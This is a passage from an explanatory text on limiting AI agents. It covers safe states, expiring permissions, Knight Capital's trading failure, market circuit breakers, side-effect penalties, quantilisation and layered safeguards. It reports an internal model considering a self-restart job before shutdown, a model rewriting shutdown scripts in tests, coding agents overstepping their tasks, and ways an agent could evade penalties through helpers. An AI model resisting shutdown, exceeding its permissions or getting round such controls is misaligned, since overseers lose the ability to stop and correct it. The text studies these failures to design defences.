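| Return to a safe state | An ordinary program completes or reverses the current step, then stops the agent | Little, if someone planned the state and tested it |

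If an agent has made a mistake, refusing the one action is usually enough, because the agent can correct the order and continue. An agent under an outsider's control may keep trying, and an adversarial agent can use refusals to work out where the limit is. A company can therefore respond more strongly as refusals accumulate, for instance by pausing a run after the third one.

### Half-finished work and safe states

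Suppose the agent is moving 100,000 customer records to a new database. It works in batches, copying the records and then deleting the originals. After 60,000 records it reaches its spending cap, and the software ends the run. Stopping there leaves those 60,000 customers unable to log in, because the website still reads the old database.

A better plan would let the company stop the work at almost any moment. The agent copies all the records without deleting any, while the website keeps using the old database and a log collects customers' changes. Software then applies those changes to the copy, compares the two databases and switches the website over. The company keeps the old database for a few weeks. Before the switch, the safe state is to abandon the copy and keep using the old database; afterwards, it is to keep using the new one. The only step that should not be interrupted is the switch,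 which may take a few seconds.

A planned safe state has four requirements:

1. Software can test for it. In this case, the website must use exactly one database, and that database must hold every current record.
2. The system can reach it from any point in the task without relying on the agent, which may be the source of the trouble. An ordinary program does the work, using a log that the agent can't edit.
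3. Enough money, time and access remain to get there. If the budget is *B* and the return costs at most *c*, the software has to stop new work once spending reaches *B* − *c*. With a budget of $500 and a return that costs up to $80, that is $420.
4. People have rehearsed it.

Rehearsing a shutdown can reveal problems in the plans for it, as US stock exchanges found. A large enough fall in share prices halts the whole US market, either for 15 minutes or for the rest of the day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and advisers from large trading firms, describes preparations in 2019 to test how the market would reopen on the morning after a full-day halt. The main exchanges turned out to have different plans for reopening, and a shared data service would have rejected their closing prices on the day of the halt. The exchanges fixed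 both problems in March 2020, the month in which the market halted four times.

### Permissions that expire

To revoke a credential, a person or program has to notice the problem and send the command. A lease is a permission that expires unless something renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton described leases in 1989 for computers that share files. If a computer crashed while holding a lease, the server only had to wait for the lease to run out.

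If a lease lasts *L* minutes, the agent keeps its access for at most *L* minutes after the last renewal. In the earlier formula for reactive safeguards, *L* replaces the time needed to notice the problem and stop the agent. With 10 bad payments a minute at $500 each, a five-minute lease limits the loss after that renewal to $25,000. A timeout similarly ends a run after a set time, such as two hours. With either safeguard, the agent stops by default, even if every alarm is broken and nobody is watching.

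The protection depends on what a renewal requires. If software renews the lease whenever the agent is still running, a misbehaving agent will keep going indefinitely. Renewal should depend on something outside the agent, such as spending that matches the plan or a manager's confirmation. The agent must not be able to renew the lease itself or get a replacement, as Microsoft's agent did when its login credential expired.

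The service that accepts the credential must also check the expiry time on every request. If it checks only at login, a connection that the agent opened earlier can stay open after the credential expires. Short leases also limit how long a revoked token keeps working, because many services accept a signed access token until it expires without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. A 15-minute token stops working within 15 minutes of being revoked, but a one-year token could keep working for months.

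Short leases make agents depend on the renewal system. If leases last five minutes and that system is down for six, every agent loses its access, including one partway through switching databases. A lease for such a task should last long enough for the agent to finish the longest step that can't be interrupted and return to a safe state.

Leases and timeouts may leave in place what the agent has already set up elsewhere. The purchasing agent might have scheduled a nightly job on another server, created a second credential with no expiry date, or opened an account with a supplier. OpenAI disclosed a related case in autumn 2026. An internal model working as a researcher's assistant read in a Slack conversation that its instance would be shut down for a system update. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, but dropped the idea and saved handover notes, warned the researcher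 about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it completed the move to the new environment on its own. OpenAI's Marcus Williams did not consider this misaligned, but warned that a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents more serious.

If the agent had created that job, ending its original run would not have stopped it. A company can reduce the gap by requiring everything an agent creates to expire no later than the agent's own permission:

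expiry(new job or credential) ≤ expiry(agent's permission).

The company's own cloud systems can enforce this rule, but an outside website where the agent has opened an account won't. For those accounts, the company needs limits on network access and a record of what the agent created, so that someone can close them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading has the longest record of general limits on software that acts by itself. One of its best-documented failures happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the failure.

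Knight's routing software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. When Knight installed new code for this software, a technician missed one of the eight servers, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that the function used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the function since.

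When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. The software turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

Knight had limits and warnings, but none of them stopped the software:

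- One account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million. If the positions grew evenly, they would have passed that amount in about a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders.
- The main risk monitor relied on people watching it. It sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.
- Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
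- Most checks on orders came before the routing software. Knight didn't compare the orders that left the router with those that had entered it.

Staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse. Knight had given its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

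A rule that required suitable limits already existed. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). Before orders reach the market, a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block two kinds:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset limit on credit or capital;
- orders that appear to be errors, because their price or size is outside set bounds or because they look like duplicates.

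Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the company had "processes" to comply. In its first enforcement action under the rule, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million.

The capital limit applies whatever the cause of a failure, so nobody had to foresee a forgotten function on an eighth server to set it. Knight took a narrower approach after an earlier loss. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in place of real prices. Knight changed that system and added the test data to a checklist. The SEC criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand" without asking whether it could stop erroneous orders from any cause.

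### Halts that backfire

A halt can also worsen the problem it is meant to contain. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker for shares. It paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in the main index and closed the market for the day after a 7% move (BOFIT, 2016).

The breaker closed the market on its first day, Monday 4 January, and again on Thursday. Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* reports that the index had fallen 5% by 9:42 on Thursday morning. After the pause, the fall reached 7% within two minutes, and trading ended at 9:59, after the market had been open for about 14 minutes in all. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days. It said the breaker had not been the main cause of the fall, but blamed it for a "magnet effect", in which investors hurry to sell before a halt locks them in and so bring the halt closer.

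Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought the two thresholds were too low and too close together. The United States had had a similar experience. The MWCB Working Group's history allows a comparison:

| Breaker | First halt | Next halt | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | 4.5% fall | About 7%, which closed the market for the day | Exchanges raised the thresholds |
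| China, January 2016 | 5% move | 7%, which closed the market for the day | Regulator suspended the breaker |
| US, March 2020 | 7% fall, on four days | 13%, never reached | Working Group advised keeping the thresholds |

Studies disagree about how strong the magnet effect is. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model in which prices swing much more sharply as a halt approaches, which makes the halt more likely. Their market data support the model. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares with their own daily price limits. By one measure, the pull towards those limits was six times as strong when the whole market was within three percentage points of a halt. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*,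 found that the Chinese halts did not stabilise the market and made prices take longer to adjust to new information.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at the 7% and 13% thresholds in March 2020. The US index fell 6.1% on 11 March and 12.2% on 16 March without reaching the next threshold either time. WFE, the trade body of the world's exchanges, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts. Both groups were judging the exchanges' own mechanism, but *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) also found calmer trading as individual shares approached their daily limits.

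The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices in March 2020 appeared to fall faster as they neared the threshold. This is weak evidence of a magnet effect, because an accelerating fall is more likely to reach the threshold anyway. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found larger price swings and more trading immediately after the market reopened following a halt, but concluded that the halts helped overall.

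The studies don't show that halts generally cause a rush. The risk seems greatest when an ordinary bad day can trigger the first halt and a much longer one follows closely.

### What carries over to AI agents

The lessons from Knight's failures apply almost directly to AI agents. A limit has to block actions, not just appear in a report, and the check has to come after the last component that can multiply those actions. If a company checks the task it gives to a purchasing agent but not the orders that the agent's helpers send, it has the same gap as Knight. Staff also need permission to disconnect the agent before looking for the cause.

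The magnet effect applies less well to agents. It depends on many traders who know the threshold and gain by acting before the others. A single agent stuck in a loop has no reason to hurry, but fifty agents that share a budget might rush to place orders before it runs out, especially if their software displays the remaining amount. An adversarial agent that expects a halt could take its most harmful action first. We can't tell from the market studies how often agents would do either. A company can reduce the incentive to rush by reserving part of the budget for each workflow, and it usually doesn't need to show agents how close they are to an alarm.

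A market is also easier to halt safely. When trading stops, investors still own the same shares, whereas an agent may be stopped halfway through changing a database. Exchanges measure prices every second, while the harm from an agent's misleading email may not show up in any number that software could monitor.

Even with good measurements, thresholds are hard to choose. The first US stock market circuit breaker, in 1988, was set to halt trading after a fall of about 12%. By 1997 the threshold was about 5%, which proved too low, so the exchanges raised it to 10% in 1998. In May 2010 the market fell about 9% within minutes and recovered without triggering a halt, and the exchanges later lowered the threshold to 7%. Companies that use agents should expect to adjust their thresholds too.

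### Keeping the stop out of the agent's reach

Knight's faulty software didn't resist being switched off, but some AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests. The most recent is DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, which rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The rates are uncertain because models often showed signs of recognising such tests.

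Stopping an agent must not depend on anything the agent can change. This applies to the meter that measures the agent's activity, the software that compares it with the limit, and the mechanism that cuts the agent off. The requirement rules out a script in the agent's own folder or a message asking the agent to stop. Instead, the software that runs the agent's virtual machine can shut it down from outside, the issuer of the agent's credentials can cancel them, and a firewall can block the agent's traffic.

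This separation is hardest for agents that maintain servers, because their job may give them control of the machines used to stop them. A company can keep those machines in a separate account that the agent cannot access. The program that returns the system to a safe state needs the same protection, because an agent that could edit it could use it to do harm.

### Automatic halts and human decisions

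During the US trading halts of March 2020, the stock exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities automatically, while staff at the futures exchange CME listened to a conference call and then stopped trading by hand. The call began before each halt, so the staff were ready, but they still took about a minute. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime, according to the MWCB Working Group.

People take much longer when nobody has prepared them. Knight needed 45 minutes, and the UK AI Security Institute took up to an hour after its alarm. Automatic halts aren't instantaneous either. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades reported after the four halts had begun. A company can't cancel an email that its agent sends after a halt begins, so staging irreversible effects remains useful.

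Waiting for a person to respond lets fewer false alarms interrupt useful work. In the earlier example, where 9 of 109 alarms were real, an automatic pause had to prevent about 11 times the harm that a needless one causes to be worthwhile. Suppose a person takes ten minutes to respond and a bad run makes $5,000 of bad payments a minute. Pausing automatically prevents $50,000 of harm, so it is cheaper than waiting if a needless pause costs less than $4,500. Interrupting a price comparison for ten minutes costs almost nothing, but interrupting the switch between two databases could cost far more. The software should therefore complete or reverse the switch before it pauses the agent.

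The two methods also work well together. Software can pause the agent automatically, and a person can then decide whether to resume or end the run. If nobody answers before the agent's lease expires, the recovery program takes the system to its safe state. The pause should usually cover only the agent that triggered it. Otherwise an outsider could stop the whole company's purchasing by planting text that makes one agent set off an alarm.

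False halts may also lead people to remove a safeguard that keeps interrupting them, as China's regulator did within a week. A company can first run a new halt in a trial mode, which records when it would have stopped an agent but doesn't stop it. A few weeks of records can show that a threshold is too low, but the company needs firmer limits to protect it during the trial.

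## Penalties on side effects and limits on optimisation

The safeguards covered so far restrict an agent from outside without changing its goals. Another approach changes the agent's objective, the score that its training or planning software tries to maximise. A side-effect penalty lowers the score when the agent makes changes that its task doesn't require. Quantilisation, a related idea, limits how hard the agent searches for a high score.

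Suppose a robot earns points for carrying a box across a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Breaking the vase doesn't affect the score, so the robot knocks it over to save two steps. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but the robot would still scratch the floor or let the cat out if that saved even one step, because neither is penalised. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use the vase example in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* to argue that listing every disruption won't work in complex environments.

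A ban on irreversible changes would be too strict, because nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. A penalty lets a valuable task outweigh some changes. At each step the agent receives

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *β* × *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁).

Here *r* is the task reward for taking action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ, where a state is a complete description of the world at one moment. The next state is *s*ₜ₊₁, and *s*′ₜ₊₁ is a baseline state to compare it with. The deviation *d* measures how much the next state differs from the baseline, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. If breaking the vase saves 2 points but adds a penalty of 5, the robot walks around it. The robot still breaks eggs to make an omelette worth 50 points, because the reward is larger than the penalty.

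### Measuring lost options

One simple measure of deviation is whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. But it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred, so a robot that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability depends on how many states the agent can no longer reach:

*d*(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ) = average over all states *x* of max(*R*(*s*′ₜ; *x*) − *R*(*s*ₜ; *x*), 0).

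*R*(*s*; *x*) is the reachability of state *x* from state *s*. The simplest version is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it can't. A discounted version reduces this value slightly for each step needed, so delays count too. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses of reachability count.

For example, suppose a robot can move anywhere in a room with three whole vases. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the half of all states in which that vase is whole, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking two makes it 0.75, and breaking all three makes it 0.875. The penalty grows with the damage, but the third vase adds only a quarter as much as the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, which might correct such distortions.

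Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a measure based on goals instead of states, called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random and have nothing to do with the task. The agent then pays for any change in its ability to achieve them:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

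AUP reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × penalty(*s*, *a*) ÷ scale(*s*).

*R* is the task reward. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the highest total reward for goal *i* that the agent could still collect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The scale is the sum of *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) over the auxiliary goals, so the penalty does not depend on the units of reward. The weight *λ* plays the same role as *β*.

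Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, putting flowers in the vase and reaching the window, each worth 10 if it does nothing now. Breaking the vase reduces the first to 0 and leaves the second at 10, so the penalty is 10. Dividing this by the scale of 20 and multiplying by *λ* = 0.67 gives a deduction of about 0.33. If reaching its destination gives a reward of 1 and a detour around the vase lowers that reward by 0.05, the robot takes the detour.

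Random goals can help because serious damage tends to interfere with many goals at once, probably including the one the designer forgot to specify. The power-seeking theorems similarly average over many possible goals. AUP penalises gains in power as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost every goal, so a measure that counts only losses wouldn't discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage improvements that people want.

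### Three baselines on a conveyor belt

The choice of baseline can create new problems. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated two in grid worlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal elsewhere. In the other, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt.

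| Baseline | The world for comparison | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | As it was when the agent started | The agent takes the sushi off the belt so that nobody can eat it |
| Inaction | As it would be now if the agent had never acted | The agent saves the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | As it would be if the agent had skipped only its last action | The agent pays little for putting a vase on the belt, because the vase breaks later |

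The first problem is interference. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the starting-state baseline penalises the agent when the person eats it. The inaction baseline solves this, because the person would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing.

But the inaction baseline leads to offsetting. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays whole. Once the agent has collected the reward, it can lower its penalty by letting the vase break.

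Under stepwise inaction, the penalty applies to each change only once, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by reversing a rescue. To catch delayed damage, the software also simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing further, both with and without its last action. This forecast can greatly increase the penalty for avoiding shutdown. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will be switched off in two steps unless it disables the switch. If the software compares only the next step, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1. If it compares staying on forever with being off, the penalty is 1 ÷ (1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor for later rewards. With their value of 0.996 for *γ*, the penalty is 250.

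Even with a forecast, doing nothing may be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing would soon cause a crash. The agent would then get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. An agent halfway through switching a company's databases has the same problem, and would need a planned safe state as its baseline.

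### Results in grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and measure, and repeated this 20 times. They judged the agents by a score the agents didn't see, on which 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the unwanted one. In a world where the shortest path pushes a box irretrievably into a corner, agents scored 0 both without a penalty and with the simple measure of whether they could return. With relative reachability or AUP, they scored close to 1. A badly designed penalty can be worse than none. In the sushi world, agents scored 0.8 without a penalty, but 0 when either measure used the starting-state baseline.

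The researchers used the hidden score to pick the best weight, *β*, for each penalty. A designer who hasn't foreseen a side effect has no such score, so the results show what the penalties can achieve with a good weight but not how to find one.

Turner and colleagues tested whether agents would avoid five behaviours: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. Most of their agents planned ahead with a perfect model of the world.

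| Agent | Worlds passed, out of 5 | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | 5 | None |
| AUP without a model of the world | 4 | Off-switch |
| AUP counting only losses | 4 | Off-switch |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | 4 | Vase |
| AUP with the starting-state baseline | 3 | Off-switch, pallet |
| Relative reachability with the inaction baseline | 3 | Off-switch, vase |
| No penalty | 2 | Crate, person, off-switch |

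The comparison doesn't establish that goals are a better measure than states. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised gains as well as losses.

Side effects returned in the crate world when the penalty weight *λ* was small, and the agent never ended an episode by reaching its goal when *λ* was above 1. Ending the episode makes every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the penalty equals the whole scale and the agent receives 1 − *λ*, which is negative for *λ* above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does useful work. This is safe only if useful behaviour appears before harmful behaviour, which nobody can check in advance for a new task.

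### SafeLife

Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, so a world with a million states needs a trillion values. Grid worlds have only dozens of states, but SafeLife, a game based on John Conway's Game of Life, has billions. Its cells live or die according to their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) concluded that both kinds of penalty needed more research before they would work in such large, changing worlds.

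In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) made attainable utility preservation (AUP) work with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a small neural network learned to compress its observations into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal, and about four million learning its task with the AUP penalty.

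The tasks were to build grey patterns or remove red cells, and the task reward did not depend on green cells. The researchers measured side effects as the difference between the green cells at the end and what they would have been without the agent. The table compares AUP with the same learning method without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
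|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder penalty on every difference from the starting state led to even fewer side effects in some tasks, but reduced reward more. It penalised an agent for moving a crate that it could easily move back, while AUP penalised this only slightly. When new cells appeared at random, agents with the crude penalty usually earned no reward.

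In the main runs, the penalty weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. In a separate test on the first task, a final weight of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. With the standard weight, the agent caused just over half as many side effects in that test as an agent without a penalty, compared with 28% as many in the main experiment. The two experiments used different random levels, and Turner and colleagues report that the results appear sensitive to the levels used. They were also surprised that one auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight.

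The main results come from levels the agents had trained on. When every episode used a new level, one version of AUP still reduced side effects without losing reward. These results are encouraging for a method that never learns to identify green cells, but a quarter to three quarters of the damage remained, depending on the task.

### Few tests on language-model agents

Researchers have hardly tested these penalties on language-model agents. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes impact measures as limited to fairly simple settings, such as grid worlds, because they require the agent to observe the state of its environment. The purchasing agent can't observe most of what its emails change. If it leaks a customer list, it can still do everything it could do before, so a penalty based on a few auxiliary goals might miss the leak.

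The closest test is by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They adapted AUP for use when an agent chooses an action, without training the agent on the penalty. In text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was. Five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The software then chose the action with the highest value of

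usefulness − *λ* × total difference between the five ratings of this action and those of the safest one.

After each step, the software raised *λ* if the action had caused an avoidable ethical violation and otherwise lowered it slightly. The user sets a target rate of violations, and these adjustments move the actual rate towards it. The table gives averages from ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

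| Setting | Violation rate | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two fifths with no measurable loss of reward, while the strictest reduced the reward by over a quarter. Overman and Bayati also prove that the average violation rate approaches the target over a long run, and they found similar control in a test on coding tasks.

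The proof assumes that a safe action is always available and that the software gets feedback after each step on whether the action did harm. The method controls an average, so Overman and Bayati consider it poorly suited to very rare disasters. In the games, a language model judged what counted as a violation. The five overseers looked for predefined kinds of wrongdoing, so the method depends more on predicting failures than AUP with random goals does.

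*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures unrequested changes by coding agents but doesn't test an impact penalty. The study ran about 7,500 harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. In a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, but overstepped in 17.1% of them when the prompt didn't. The software around the model had an even larger effect. Products that act by default overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for one that asks before continuing.

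In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued real coding sessions with three recent models and found milder behaviour. Average overeagerness was between 1.4 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten sessions got the lowest score. But a low average does not rule out occasional serious damage.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that guidelines and purpose-built tools reduced unwanted behaviour by 52% in one agent and 32% in another. Training against bad examples has been less promising so far. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that small agents trained on both good examples and wrong tool calls did no better than those trained on good examples alone. That experiment didn't use relative reachability or AUP, so it provides little evidence of how a full penalty would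 perform.

### Quantilisation and its bound

An agent that always picks the highest-scoring action will find any action that is scored too highly. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without caring whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, proposed the quantiliser as a safer alternative in a 2016 paper.

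A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution *p*, which gives the probability that some trusted source would take each action. For the purchasing agent, the source could be an experienced clerk. The quantiliser then works in three steps:

1. Rank the possible actions by score.
2. Keep the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction *q* of the clerk's probability.
3. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to how often the clerk would take it.

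With *q* = 0.01, the agent acts like the clerk on the best 1% of occasions, as judged by the score. A smaller *q* brings higher scores and more risk. *Q*(*a*), the quantiliser's probability of taking action *a*, is *p*(*a*)/*q* for the actions it keeps and 0 for the rest. If an action falls on the boundary, the quantiliser keeps only part of its probability. Therefore

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *p*(*a*)/*q* for every action *a*.

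Let *h*(*a*) be the expected harm of action *a*, which can't be negative. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *p*(*a*)*h*(*a*).

The left side is the quantiliser's expected harm, and the right side is 1/*q* times the clerk's. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or why. No other method that stays within the cap *p*(*a*)/*q* can get a higher expected score, because the quantiliser gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows.

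Suppose one in a million of the clerk's actions causes a disaster. With *q* = 0.01, the quantiliser's rate is at most 100 times as high, or one in 10,000 per action. Over 100 actions, the chance of a disaster is at most 1%. Over 10,000 actions, the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything, while the clerk's risk over those actions would be at most 1%. An agent that makes 500 tool calls a day would reach 10,000 in 20 days. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to series of decisions and shows how to compute the best policy efficiently, but it assumes that costs are independent.

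Software can get a similar guarantee from a language model by drawing *N* answers and using the one with the highest score. The chance that a given action *a* is among the *N* answers is at most *N* × *p*(*a*), so expected harm is at most *N* times that of a single answer drawn from the model. Choosing the best of 100 answers therefore has the same bound as *q* = 0.01.

Developers commonly use a different method to keep a language model close to a trusted one. During training, they penalise the KL divergence, which is the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over what the new model does. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that this doesn't protect against a reward whose errors are occasionally enormous. Because the divergence is an average, it can stay low even when a rare action becomes far more likely. For example, training can raise the probability of a disaster from one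 in a million to one in a hundred with a divergence of only 0.08. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 can have a divergence of 4.6, but it makes no action more than 100 times as likely, so the probability of the same disaster is at most one in 10,000.

### Objections and replies

The usual reply to the interference and offsetting objections to side-effect penalties is to use a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. But suppose a robot opens a door, and the wind will blow over a vase unless the robot closes it again. If the penalty includes a forecast of later effects, the robot is penalised for opening the door. Closing the door also changes what will happen to the vase, so attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises the robot again for preventing the damage. A penalty that counts only losses avoids this second penalty, but it doesn't discourage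 an agent from disabling its off-switch.

An agent might also get around the penalty by acting through a second agent, because AUP measures only what the first agent can achieve. Suppose the purchasing agent starts a helper that collects money and credentials but doesn't give it access to them. The purchasing agent's own abilities stay the same, so its penalty can stay near zero while the helper becomes powerful. A designer could extend the measure to include what the helper can achieve, but then the software has to recognise what counts as a helper, which might be a program, another company's agent or a person following instructions. External limits are simpler here, because a shared budget also covers any helper that runs on the company's systems.

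The safety of quantilisation depends on how much harm the trusted distribution already contains. If the clerk causes a disaster once in a thousand actions, quantilisation with *q* = 0.01 only guarantees that the chance of a disaster is at most 10% per action. Very low rates are also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a company would need about three million actions without a disaster. The rate can also change with the situation, since a language model that has just read a poisoned invoice may be far more dangerous than usual.

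Replacing the clerk with a model that predicts the clerk adds a further weakness. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that a KL penalty towards such a predictive model can fail to control an advanced agent. Models in 2024 were too weak to show exactly this failure, but their experiment training a language model suggested that it could matter in practice. They propose replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with the more cautious "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

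Another objection is that quantilisers are too weak. If only one in a million of the clerk's ideas would solve a problem, an agent choosing from the best 1% will probably miss it. Lowering *q* enough to find the idea raises the permitted harm by the same factor. A quantiliser is therefore better suited to routine purchasing, where the clerk's better choices are good enough, than to research that needs an idea nobody has had.

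### Training has to instil the objective

A side-effect penalty in training works only if the agent learns to avoid side effects, whereas a spending cap works whatever the agent has learned, as long as every payment passes through it. The penalty changes the scores during training, and once training ends, only the learned behaviour remains. An agent that earned high scores by leaving vases alone may have learned to be careful in general, or only with vases in rooms like the ones it trained in, and its training scores would be the same either way. Turner and colleagues also warn that AUP agents can still make damaging mistakes during training.

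A learned penalty can help when a mistaken agent would otherwise take a destructive shortcut, but not when the agent misjudges the effect of its action. PocketOS's agent assumed that its deletion would affect only a test environment, so it might have expected a small penalty. An agent under prompt injection might remain cautious during the planted task and be reluctant to delete a database, but nobody has measured whether it would. The penalty gives no assurance against an adversarial agent, because training may have failed to instil the intended objective, or something else may have overridden that objective.

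Software outside the model can apply some of these ideas without relying on training. It can draw 100 answers from a trusted model and choose among them, or subtract a penalty before it selects an action, as Overman and Bayati did. The company then needs complete mediation, as with any other external limit. It also needs a trustworthy source of ratings or actions, because the agent being restrained can still influence the choice if it supplies them.

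## Independent layers and the 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Every safeguard described so far has gaps. Companies therefore combine safeguards, so that harm occurs only when several fail at once. How much this helps depends mainly on whether one cause can defeat them all.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three layers protect the purchasing company's payments: a spending cap, a list of approved suppliers, and a 24-hour hold during which a manager can cancel. Each layer misses one bad payment in 100. If the layers fail independently, so that a failure in one makes the others no more likely to fail, a bad payment gets past all three with probability

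1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that a single administrator's password controls all three layers, and that in one case in 1,000 whoever is behind the bad payment has that password. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. If *c* is the probability of the shared cause and *p* is the probability that a layer fails for reasons of its own, all *n* layers fail with probability

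*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ⁿ.

With *c* = 0.001, *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 3, the result is about 1 in 1,000. The shared password has made joint failure about 1,000 times likelier. Some obvious improvements hardly change this:

| Improvement | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Add a fourth layer that the same password controls | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Make each layer ten times as reliable | About 1 in 1,000 |
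| Make theft of the password ten times rarer | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Add a fourth layer that the password doesn't control | About 1 in 100,000 |

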